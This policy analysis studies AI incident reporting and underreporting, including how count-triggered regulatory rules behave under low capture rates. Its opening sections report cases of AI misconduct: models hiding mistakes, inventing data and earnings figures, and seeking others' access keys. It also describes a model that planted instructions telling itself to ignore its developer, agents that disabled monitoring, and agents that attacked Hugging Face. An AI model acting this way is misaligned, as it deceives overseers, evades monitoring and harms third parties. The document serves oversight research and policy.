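On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for disclosing cases of misbehaviour, along with six new cases. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

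| Track | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much a case matters. Its employees can appeal to senior leaders if they think a case should be public and their colleagues overrule them.

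The two short deadlines are close to or shorter than California's 15 days, and they apply to events that no law covers. But the procedure is slowest for cases that involve third parties, which would presumably have included both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, though legal and security obligations can hold back the details.

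Most of the six cases would probably never have reached a newspaper. An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. Other models concealed mistakes or invented missing historical data during training. One searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings figures when it couldn't retrieve the ones it had been asked for.

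By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

### More disclosures, or more misbehaviour?

Plotting these cases by publication date would show almost nothing before the summer and then a steep rise, a quite different pattern from when they occurred. Fortune reports that most of the 19 happened in May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The earliest of the six cases published in September happened about 11 months earlier, in October.

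The increase in September and October therefore reflects mostly more searching and reporting. After Hugging Face raised the alarm, OpenAI and outsiders found other attacks by OpenAI's agents, and the new procedure gave employees a way to report cases. The device maker BD's late reports came from a similar search of old records.

The dates don't prove that misbehaviour was steady, either. A company that starts searching in July will probably begin with recent logs, so a cluster in May and June could reflect where it looked. More capable models may also be misbehaving more. A research lead at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because security controls were inadequate and models had advanced faster than the company expected.

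For the same reason, the number of published cases is a poor way to compare developers. OpenAI may have more problems than its rivals, or it may have searched harder and published more of what it found. Its spokesman told Boone that the California lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report about agents that disabled monitoring. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer, much as hospital staff have worried that a device report would turn up in court.

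### What OpenAI knew and what it published

The California lawsuit provides rare evidence of how many incidents a developer knew of but did not publish. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, it had published at most 34% of the incidents it knew of.

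The comparison is rough because the 27 and the 80 might not follow the same definition. Several of OpenAI's published cases involve invented data or concealed mistakes, which may not count as a loss of control. Some of the remaining incidents may also be under investigation, which would make them late rather than unreported. The 80 is also hard to check. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". In a passage of the complaint quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says it received little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

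Either way, the 80 includes only incidents OpenAI had noticed. If OpenAI had noticed half of all such incidents, its publications would have covered about 17% of the total; if it had noticed a tenth, about 3%.

### How much monitoring misses

Developers find most incidents inside their own systems through monitoring, so weak monitoring means a low detection rate. According to CyberScoop, METR has told the US Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI's research found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

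METR's most detailed public assessment of a developer's safety claims is its October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. In that section, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but it based that judgment mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

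METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated how much the company was likely to catch.

Even with this access, METR could not establish how much the monitoring missed, and it was not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Estimating a detection rate would require a reference standard for the same agents' behaviour, which METR's review did not provide. Because the review concerns Anthropic, it also provides no direct evidence about monitoring at OpenAI or Google.

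### Which filter loses the most

The legal definition of an incident keeps more incidents out of legally required reports than any other factor. OpenAI knew of more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents, but Fischer and Presta found no publicly known escape that clearly met the definition in California's SB 53. A developer could therefore have complied fully with the law and had nothing to report in a year of widely publicised hacks. Those incidents are out of scope rather than underreported, but the regulator lacks the information either way.

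The largest measured loss of incidents from the public record occurs at disclosure. According to the lawsuit's figures, OpenAI had not yet published roughly two thirds of the incidents it had detected. A broader law would not automatically fix this, since hospitals failed to report two thirds of the harmful events that they knew about and were required to report.

Undetected incidents could outnumber those lost to narrow definitions or weak enforcement, but nobody has measured them. The little evidence available is not reassuring. OpenAI missed an attack by hundreds of its own agents until the victim called, and took about two months to find the Medicare breach. A wider definition and strict enforcement would add only the incidents that developers already know about.

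The drafters of California's SB 53 expected to learn more about AI risks from the reports it generated. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence while the government checks their claims. It argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

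### Why the known cases give no capture rate

The 34% figure (27 of 80) is at best the pass rate of one filter at one company. It can't be treated as a capture rate because the total number of incidents, including those OpenAI did not notice, is unknown. The other developers' unpublished lists are also unknown.

Developers also have no agreed unit for counting incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, counts as one incident, as do the 17,000 posts on the German wiki. One of OpenAI's published cases covers 27 summaries in which a model had planted instructions to itself. Another developer that counted each agent or summary separately could report hundreds of incidents for the same behaviour.

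Capture-recapture would not help with the lists as they stand, because OpenAI adds incidents to its own list once outsiders report them. Suppose OpenAI's list has 80 incidents and outsiders have found five. All five are on both lists, so the formula gives 80 × 5 / 5 = 80 incidents in total, which implies that OpenAI has missed nothing, even if the true number is 800. To avoid this, investigators would need to know which of the five OpenAI had found before anyone told it. OpenAI had not found the Hugging Face attack and reportedly did know about the wiki, but two cases are far too few for an estimate.

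## What would missing reports do to a rule triggered by incident counts?

The effect of a rule triggered by incident counts depends on the capture rate, the share of incidents that get reported, which nobody has measured for AI. For example, suppose a regulator wants to review any product that causes about 40 harmful events a year. It believes a quarter of these events are reported to it, so it sets the threshold at ten reports a year.

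### Ten reports out of 40 events

A product that causes 40 events a year on average might cause 33 one year and 46 the next. If the events occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, a formula that gives the chance of each possible count from the average alone. If each event also has the same independent chance *p* of reaching the regulator, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution too, with an average of *p*λ, where λ is the average number of events a year, reported or not. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes this two-stage model as the usual way to treat incomplete counts.

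With an average of μ reports a year, the chance of exactly *k* reports is

*e*^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. If the capture rate is 10%, then μ is 0.1 × 40, or 4. The chance of no reports at all is *e*^(−4), or 1.8%, and the chance of exactly four is 20%. Adding up the chances of every count from zero to nine gives 99.2%, which leaves 0.8% for ten or more.

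Four reports a year arrive three months apart on average, so the average wait for the tenth is two and a half years.

| Capture rate | Average reports a year | Chance of ten or more in a year | Average wait for the tenth report | True events by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 99.5% | 0.5 years | 20 |
| 25% | 10 | 54% | 1 year | 40 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.8% | 2.5 years | 100 |
| 6% | 2.4 | 0.02% | 4.2 years | 167 |

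The product is equally harmful in every row. If the regulator is right that the capture rate is 25%, the review starts in about half of all years, because the threshold equals the average number of reports. If the rate is really 10%, the chance falls to about a sixty-seventh of that, because the threshold of ten reports would be two and a half times the average, and a Poisson count with that average rarely gets so high.

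The waits in the table apply to a running total that never resets. If the count restarts every January, three reports from one year do not count toward the ten needed in the next. The rule would then trigger about once in 120 years at a capture rate of 10%, and about once in 5,000 years at 6%.

Missing reports can delay or prevent a trigger, but they cannot by themselves cause a false one. A product that passes the threshold on genuine reports has therefore probably caused at least as much harm as the count suggests. A year with few or no reports is much weaker evidence of safety. At a capture rate of 6%, a product that causes 40 events a year has a 9% chance of producing no reports that year.

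Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues studied this problem in drug safety. In *Spontaneous reporting* (1991), they asked how many cases a regulator needs before it issues a warning. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting* (1992), they modelled the probability that at least one case is reported and the probability that the regulator concludes the link with the drug is not a coincidence. Both probabilities depended on the capture rate, the number of patients treated, how common the illness was without the drug and how much the drug raised the risk. Both were generally low, so they inferred that a new risk found through reports probably involves a strong effect.

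### Lowering the threshold

A regulator could respond to underreporting by lowering the threshold. If it knows that the capture rate is 6%, it can expect 2.4 reports from 40 events and set the threshold at two. The rule would then trigger in 69% of years instead of 0.02%.

But if the capture rate is 50%, a threshold of two is far too low. A product that causes only four events a year would average two reports a year, and the regulator would review it in 59% of years. The right threshold is 40*p*, where *p* is the capture rate. That is 20 reports at a capture rate of 50% and two or three at 6%.

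The reports alone are not enough to determine which threshold is right. Ten reports could come from 20 events at a capture rate of 50% or from about 167 at 6%. Brennan and colleagues point out that a perfect capture rate always fits such data as well as any other rate, provided that the true number of events is correspondingly small. Waiting for more data does not help, because ten reports a year for a decade would fit both explanations equally well.

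Chance adds less uncertainty to the estimated number of events than the unknown capture rate does. If a product has ten reports in a year, the standard 95% interval for its long-run average is 4.8 to 18.4 reports a year. That means 10 to 37 events a year at a capture rate of 50% and 80 to 307 at 6%, two ranges that do not overlap.

Analysts sometimes try to separate harm from reporting with other data, such as how well staffed a local health service is. This works poorly without outside information. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which a known factor influenced reporting, and they could not tell from the results whether the factor made reporting better or worse, however strong its effect. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, faced the same difficulty with tuberculosis in Brazil. They could correct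 the local counts because separate studies had estimated the national capture rate at 91%, 84% and 87% in three successive years, but there are no comparable studies for AI.

Underreporting would also delay a rule that divides reports by exposure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of how developers, evaluators and regulators interact, includes a regulator that responds at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. If that regulator received reports of only 6% of incidents, the true rate would have to reach 0.83 before it took its mildest step.

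### When the capture rate changes

Reports can rise while harm falls, as happened with bird strikes. Suppose a product causes 100 events one year and 70 the next, while the capture rate rises from 10% to 20%. Expected reports then rise from 10 to 14, and the chance of triggering the ten-report rule rises from 54% to 89%.

The opposite error, missing a real increase, is at least as serious. If events rise from 100 to 150 while the share reported falls from 10% to 5%, expected reports drop from 10 to 7.5, and the chance of a review drops from 54% to 22%.

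The capture rate for AI incidents could rise or fall. Trout and colleagues expect public attention to bring in more reports as AI use grows. But if they are right that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents overall, a threshold that suited 2023 would now be too high.

### Two firms that cause equal harm

Suppose two firms each cause 40 events a year. One monitors its products closely and reports what it finds, so its capture rate is 60% and it files about 24 reports. The other monitors less closely, so its capture rate is 10% and it files about four. Under the ten-report rule, the regulator would almost certainly review the diligent firm, but would have a 0.8% chance of reviewing the other.

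Even if the diligent firm halved its harmful events to 20, it would still file 12 reports on average and face a review in 76% of years. It files its tenth report after 17 events on average, compared with 100 for the careless firm.

Regulators face the same difficulty when they compare two drugs. In *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues (1996) note that unequal reporting can exaggerate a real difference, hide it or reverse it. They propose calculating how much the capture rates could differ before a conclusion no longer holds. In the example of the two firms, the diligent firm has six times as many reports as its rival. Leaving chance aside, the conclusion that it causes more harm does not hold if its capture rate is at least six times its rival's, as it is here.

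In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied blood clots in the veins after surgery, which officials used as a measure of hospital quality. Doctors find many of these clots only if they order a scan. The researchers used insurance claims for about 955,000 operations at 2,786 American hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned.

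| | Quarter that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The clot rates are adjusted for differences in patients' risk, though probably not perfectly, and some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients had more symptoms. But hospitals with more accreditations and other marks of quality had higher clot rates, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, even though they gave recommended preventive treatment slightly more often. This is another sign that the measure was misleading. A rule that penalised high clot rates would have most affected the hospitals that looked for clots most often.

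Carmakers also differ in how well they can detect crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires them to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA warns that manufacturers vary widely in how well their cars can record and transmit crash data, and that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner reports it. In comments to the agency, Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. A manufacturer whose cars transmitted crash data automatically would have had both crashes on record immediately.

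Counts of AI incidents already vary with disclosure. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 public records of AI agents failing or proving vulnerable, and warn that "counts track who publishes". Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often. News-based databases instead over-represent large, English-speaking firms, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. A rule triggered by counts from either kind of source would partly regulate firms for being open or newsworthy.

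### Reports that do not represent new harm

Duplicate reports can trigger a rule even when harm hasn't increased. Suppose a product causes 20 events a year, half the number the regulator considers serious enough for a review, and the capture rate is 25%. The product averages five reports a year and has a 3% chance of reaching the ten that trigger a review. If each report enters the database twice, five reports are enough, and the chance rises to 56%.

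Duplicates are common. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records into others, so the unmerged list had about five entries for every four events. Central checks do not catch all of them. *Post-Marketing Reporting Patterns of Ceftazidime–Avibactam and Ceftolozane–Tazobactam*, a study of two antibiotics, could not rule out leftover duplicates in the European drug-reaction database, even though the database has its own procedures for removing them.

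Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harm is so severely underreported that even a database with some double counting is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Their argument is fair for the databases' totals, but weaker for a rule about one product, because the double counting may be concentrated on that product. Correcting for underreporting also magnifies the error. If 6% of incidents are assumed to be reported, a single duplicate adds about 17 nonexistent incidents to the estimate.

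Repeated reports of the same incident are useful if the regulator keeps track of them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) shows that when residents report an incident independently and at a steady rate, the repeats can be used to estimate how readily people report, and therefore how many incidents probably went unreported. AI reports rarely meet those conditions, since one news story often prompts the next. Kumar and colleagues do not think they can estimate how many events they missed from their own duplicates, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample.

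Publicity has a similar effect to duplication. If a news story raises the capture rate for the same 20 events from 25% to 60%, the average number of reports rises from five to 12 and the chance of a review from 3% to 76%. News of one company's review could also increase reporting about a competitor enough to push it over the threshold.

Coincidence can also produce a false trigger when many people use a product. *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting* (Begaud et al., 1994) uses a Poisson model to calculate how many reports of an illness a regulator should expect even if the drug is harmless, given the background risk, the number of patients and the share of cases reported. In most situations it considers, coincidence could explain at most one to three reports, so more than three reports of a very rare illness are a strong warning.

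For example, suppose an illness affects one person in a million each year, 500,000 people take the drug, and the capture rate is 10%. The expected number of coincidental reports is 0.05, and the chance of four or more is about one in four million.

Coincidence becomes a serious problem when the harm is common and the product is widely used. If the harm affects one person in 10,000 each year and a million people use the product, 100 users will suffer it even if the product causes none of these cases. If people blame the product and report 10% of the cases, there will be ten reports on average, with a 54% chance of triggering the rule. If the number of users doubles, the chance rises to 99.5%. Popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so complaints about a harm such as depression could easily trigger the rule by coincidence.

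Some entries describe no harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, 285 of the 487 records are disclosures of security weaknesses or demonstrations by researchers, and only five of those involved actual harm. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, none of which involved harm. Such disclosures and demonstrations may well justify fixing a product, but a threshold meant for injuries should not count them.

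### Rules that a single report can trigger

A regulator could instead require a review after a single report, for example of a death or of an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. The rule then fails only if every event goes unreported. Each event has a chance of 1 − *p* of being missed, and the chance that all *n* events are missed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is

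1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a capture rate of 50%, the chance is 50% after one event, 75% after two and 97% after five.

| Capture rate | Events needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 6% | 49 |

A rule triggered by a single report tolerates underreporting much better than one that requires ten. At a capture rate of 6%, a product that causes 40 events a year has a 91% chance of triggering the single-report rule within the year, compared with 0.02% for the ten-report rule. But a single-report rule is most attractive for harms so severe that the regulator would want to act after the first one, and the first event has only a 6% chance of triggering the rule.

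A single-report rule is also much easier to trigger by mistake. If a product receives one mistaken report every two years on average, the rule will trigger wrongly in 39% of years.

Someone also has to recognise that a report meets the rule's criteria. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes eight criteria, tests them on ten documented AI incidents and variations on them, and identifies four design patterns that explain why current frameworks systematically overlook some incidents. Suppose a rule required a report to satisfy all eight criteria, and early reports contained the evidence for each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Officials would recognise only 43% of the qualifying events reported to them. If half of qualifying events were reported, the number of events needed for a 95% chance of triggering the rule would rise from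 five to 13.

### Three kinds of AI incident

The capture rates below are illustrations borrowed from other fields. They show how differently the same rule could work for different harms.

| Kind of incident | Illustrative capture rate | Events behind ten reports | Events needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accidents clearly due to an AI system | 50–90% | 11–20 | 2–5 |
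| Incidents inside developers | 5–35% | 29–200 | 7–59 |
| Diffuse harm to users | 0.5–5% | 200–2,000 | 59–598 |

Public accidents include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The top of the range comes from damaging bird strikes on commercial aircraft and tuberculosis in Brazil, both with capture rates of around 90%. The bottom comes from British employers, who report about half of the injuries the law requires them to. In all these cases the harm is fairly easy to recognise and someone is expected to report it.

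The aviation comparison may be too optimistic for cars. Trained staff inspect airliners regularly, but most cars with driver-assistance systems belong to private owners, and after a crash it may be unclear whether the system was on. Some reports also arrive late. In a 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA identified numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. A yearly count could miss those crashes even if Tesla eventually reported every one.

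Hospitals are the closest analogy for incidents inside developers, because the organisation where the harm occurs also has to detect and report it. On the rough estimate given earlier, only about 12% of reportable harm in American hospitals reached the authorities. The top of the range, 35%, is close to the share of known loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had published, according to California's lawsuit. Because that share covers only known incidents, using 35% assumes that developers notice every incident.

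The bottom of the range allows for incomplete monitoring. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of misbehaving AI agents, collects several known undercounts. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases, and Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. If monitors cover 20% of activity and detect three quarters of the incidents in it, and the developer reports about a third of those, the capture rate is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.34, or about 5%. These figures come from different companies and very few cases, so they show only that a rate this low is possible.

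Developers differ from hospitals in ways that could raise or lower the reporting rate. They can search stored logs for incidents nobody noticed at the time, which hospitals can do only if someone wrote the harm down. But an AI agent can hide what it did, and OpenAI has said reviewing its logs will take months. A confidential report to a regulator might also be easier to obtain than a public one. All this assumes a broad definition of an incident, and a rule that counted only incidents reportable under California's law might have none to count.

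Diffuse harm includes a chatbot gradually making a user more isolated, or many people losing small amounts through bad advice. Comparable harms in other fields are rashes after the MMR vaccine, fewer than 1% of which reached the US reporting system, and mass-market fraud, where about 4.8% of victims make a formal complaint. In both cases, each victim suffers fairly little harm and gains little by reporting it.

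AI harms may be reported even less often than these analogies suggest. A rash appears within days, and most fraud victims eventually know that they have lost money. Jiao and colleagues, who studied AI incidents involving children, observe that dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. If nobody connects the harm with the chatbot, the capture rate is zero, and even a threshold of one report would not trigger the rule. However, chatbot companies keep records of conversations, so they could look for some of this harm directly, which is impossible with rashes.

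Whether a count-based rule is triggered depends on the number of events as well as the capture rate. A harm that affects a million people a year would produce 5,000 reports even at a capture rate of 0.5%, and would pass a threshold of ten reports within a day. The rule is therefore most likely to miss harms that are both rarely reported and moderately rare.

### Events that come in bursts, and firms that respond to the rule

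The Poisson model assumes that events occur independently, which is often wrong for AI. Copies of one model can fail in the same way at the same time, and agents can influence one another. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were among about 1,200 that shared a message board.

Suppose the 40 events a year come in bursts of ten, with four bursts a year on average, and the regulator receives reports of either all ten events in a burst or none. One reported burst is then enough to trigger the rule.

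| Capture rate | Chance of triggering, independent events | Chance of triggering, bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 86% |
| 25% | 54% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 6% | 0.02% | 21% |

Bursts make whether the rule triggers depend more on chance. At high capture rates the rule becomes less reliable, and at low ones it becomes far more likely to trigger than the simple model predicts. Stoner and colleagues describe the negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson does, but to use it for a new kind of harm, the regulator would need to know how much the counts vary.

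What counts as one incident can matter even more. Kumar and colleagues record a whole campaign as one incident, however many victims it has. If the regulator did the same with each burst, the product would have four incidents a year on average, and only a 0.8% chance of reaching ten even with perfect reporting.

Reports can also come in bursts when the events do not. A firm that averages 2.4 reports a year could let them accumulate for five years and then file 12 at once, as some device makers appear to have done on a larger scale. A rule that counts by filing date would trigger on harm spread over five years, whereas one that counts by event date would probably never trigger.

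The model also treats the capture rate as fixed, but firms and their staff may report less once reports have consequences. This appears to have happened in Denmark in the late 1990s. Christensen (2007), a director of the Danish aviation authority, recounts in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that in 1997 a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996. The drop was probably due to less reporting rather than safer flying.

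In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory and confidential, and banned prosecutions based on a person's own report. Flight-safety reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because all three changes came at once, the figures do not show how much each contributed. PSQH's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* describes large increases in reporting in other systems that became confidential, and attributes the earlier underreporting to fear of retribution.

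A triggering rule creates a similar disincentive, because each report brings the firm closer to regulation. Suppose the regulator measured a capture rate of 25% before the rule existed and used it to set a threshold of ten reports. If the rate halves once the rule takes effect, the chance of a review for a product that causes 40 events a year falls from 54% to 3%. The disincentive is strongest just below the threshold. A firm that has filed nine reports by November has a strong reason to decide that the next event does not meet the definition.

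## How could a triggering rule be made to work despite missing reports?

A triggering rule makes regulation wait for evidence, and whether governments should wait in this way is itself in dispute.

### Should regulation wait for incidents?

In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics to advise on an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that rules should be proportionate to risk, and that a system for reporting harm is a first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulating. Experts disagree about whether the worst harms are months or decades away, so a strict rule written now could burden useful products and miss the real danger. The report also accepts simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, so governments would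 not have to wait for a disaster before acting. It points out that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

Announcing a trigger in advance also helps because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what to do if certain things happen. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that anyone sincerely in favour of evidence-based regulation should name such triggers, because otherwise they can answer each new piece of evidence by asking for more.

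Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence delays the rules that would produce the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A good record can also precede a catastrophe. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded. Tobacco and oil companies called for more research to delay regulation.

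Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to keep documents and report incidents. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits, but they think it is a reason to impose documentation and reporting duties at once.

Both camps want incident reporting, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree mainly about how much harm should be visible before the government imposes binding limits.

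Underreporting supports the case made by Casper and colleagues, because a threshold of ten reports may correspond to 167 events, and because the firms that would face the new rules hold most of the evidence. It also supports the case of those who fear hasty regulation, because reports can rise due to publicity or better reporting, as they did with bird strikes. Both arguments are reasons to measure the capture rate. A government can require this measurement without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

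### Auditing a random sample of logs

A regulator could measure the capture rate by having auditors read a random sample of a developer's logs, the stored records of what its models did. Suppose a developer has 20 million logs from one year, and auditors read 10,000 of them and find five reportable incidents. The best estimate for the year is then 10,000 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 3,200 to 23,300. If the developer reported 600, its capture rate was about 6%, with a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 18.5%.

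That range is wide, but it would refute a developer's claim to report half of its incidents. Reading four times as many logs and finding four times as many incidents would narrow it to between 3.9% and 9.8%.

Random sampling works badly for rare events. If a severe kind of incident occurred 40 times in the 20 million logs, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 2% chance of containing one. Auditors would need to read about 1.4 million logs for a 95% chance. The same problem affects the audits of AI-assisted research inside developers that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits. The paper suggests choosing some audits at random, so that trends can be measured, and others because of warning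 signs.

Auditors can combine the two approaches by sampling suspicious and ordinary logs separately. Suppose the developer's automated monitor flags 1% of logs as suspicious, and auditors read 5,000 flagged logs and 5,000 unflagged ones.

| Logs | Total | Incidents in the 5,000 read | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 200,000 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 19.8 million | 1 | About 4,000 |

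The monitor seems to have caught two thirds of the incidents. But the single incident found in the unflagged logs is compatible with anywhere from 100 to 22,000 missed incidents, so the monitor's true detection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 99%. The auditors should have spent most of their time on the unflagged logs. If they had read only flagged logs, they would not have known about the estimated 4,000 incidents the monitor missed.

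### Blind spots, privacy and cost

An audit can miss the same incidents as the developer's own monitoring. Nobody can read 1.4 million logs by hand, so auditors will want to search them with AI, perhaps with the same model the developer uses. If the audit misses whatever the monitoring misses, the developer's reports will look complete even though they aren't. This is the same problem as positive dependence between two lists.

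Regulators can partly test how many incidents auditors miss by planting staged ones in the sample. If auditors find 70 of 100 staged incidents and five real ones, the sample probably contains about seven real incidents. However, the staged incidents can include only the kinds of misbehaviour their writers have thought of.

Some incidents leave no usable log. Agents at OpenAI have disabled monitoring, and a record of a conversation rarely shows what the user did afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools as essential to an investigation, and notes that news-based databases collect none of them. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends in its policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (18 September 2026) that governments specify which data frontier developers must keep and require more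 reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible. Without such rules, a developer could improve its audit results by keeping fewer logs.

Privacy is a more serious objection to sampling chatbot logs than to ordinary incident reports, because a random sample would include people's medical worries and quarrels with their families. Bommasani and colleagues think that most of the disclosures they propose raise no privacy problem, but they make an exception for detailed data on use. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, read copies without names and take away only totals. Even so, a long conversation can identify someone who never gives a name, and users would have to be told that strangers might read what they wrote.

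The cost looks manageable for a few large developers. At five minutes a log, one person could read 10,000 logs in about 21 weeks of full-time work, although records of long agent tasks would take far longer. By comparison, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, so even a modest audit programme would need new funding.

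### How regulators search for harm from medicines

Active surveillance of medicines offers a way to search private records without collecting them. The FDA's Sentinel system, begun in 2008, leaves medical and insurance records with the organisations that hold them. The FDA sends the same query to each organisation, which runs it on its own data and returns the results. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, described earlier, can check for harm as new records arrive, instead of waiting for a study to finish.

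These systems supply the comparison group that spontaneous reports lack, so they could in principle detect a harm like the heart attacks caused by Vioxx. They supplement reports rather than replace them, because someone must usually suspect a particular harm before anyone can query for it.

University researchers can also follow up suspicious cases. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 proposal for AI incident reporting by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes RADAR, an American project in which academics have investigated possible drug reactions since 1998. RADAR identified reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed, and its findings led to changes in drug labels. The evidence that it worked faster than the FDA comes from the project's own researchers.

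An AI regulator could copy Sentinel by sending every developer the same query, without collecting the conversations themselves. For example, it could ask for a count of conversations in which a user mentions suicide and the chatbot encourages it. But medical records are a better source than chatbot logs, because doctors write them for their own reasons and they show what happened to the patient. A chatbot log usually ends when the user closes the window, so measuring the effect on users would require surveys, or links to hospital and coroners' records, which raise the privacy problem again. Because developers would be reporting on themselves, someone would also have to check a random sample of their answers.

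### Reports from outside the developer

Users, victims, outside researchers and employees can report incidents that a developer missed or kept to itself. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries and recommends several channels, each aimed at people likely to know of incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

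A government website for complaints would probably receive only a small share of them. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A regulator that wants to hear from chatbot users may therefore need to require companies to accept complaints and pass them on.

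Extra channels also let analysts measure how much the channels overlap. In the FAA's wildlife strike database, air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the records and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. The other sources had therefore reported only about half of the strikes that air traffic staff reported. If the two groups reported independently, the database contained about 54% of all strikes. They may not have been independent, but the result is close to Dolbeer's estimate of 47% for civil aviation as a whole.

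To do the same calculation for AI, the regulator would have to record who found each incident first, because developers may add incidents to their own lists after outsiders report them. The estimate would also cover only incidents that users could notice, which excludes most incidents inside a developer's organization.

Whistleblowers are too few for a calculation of this kind, but one may reveal an incident that would otherwise stay secret. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections focus on violations of the law. Those protections might not apply to an employee who revealed an escape that no reporting rule covered. Outside researchers could also expose flaws, but developers' terms of service often forbid the necessary tests.

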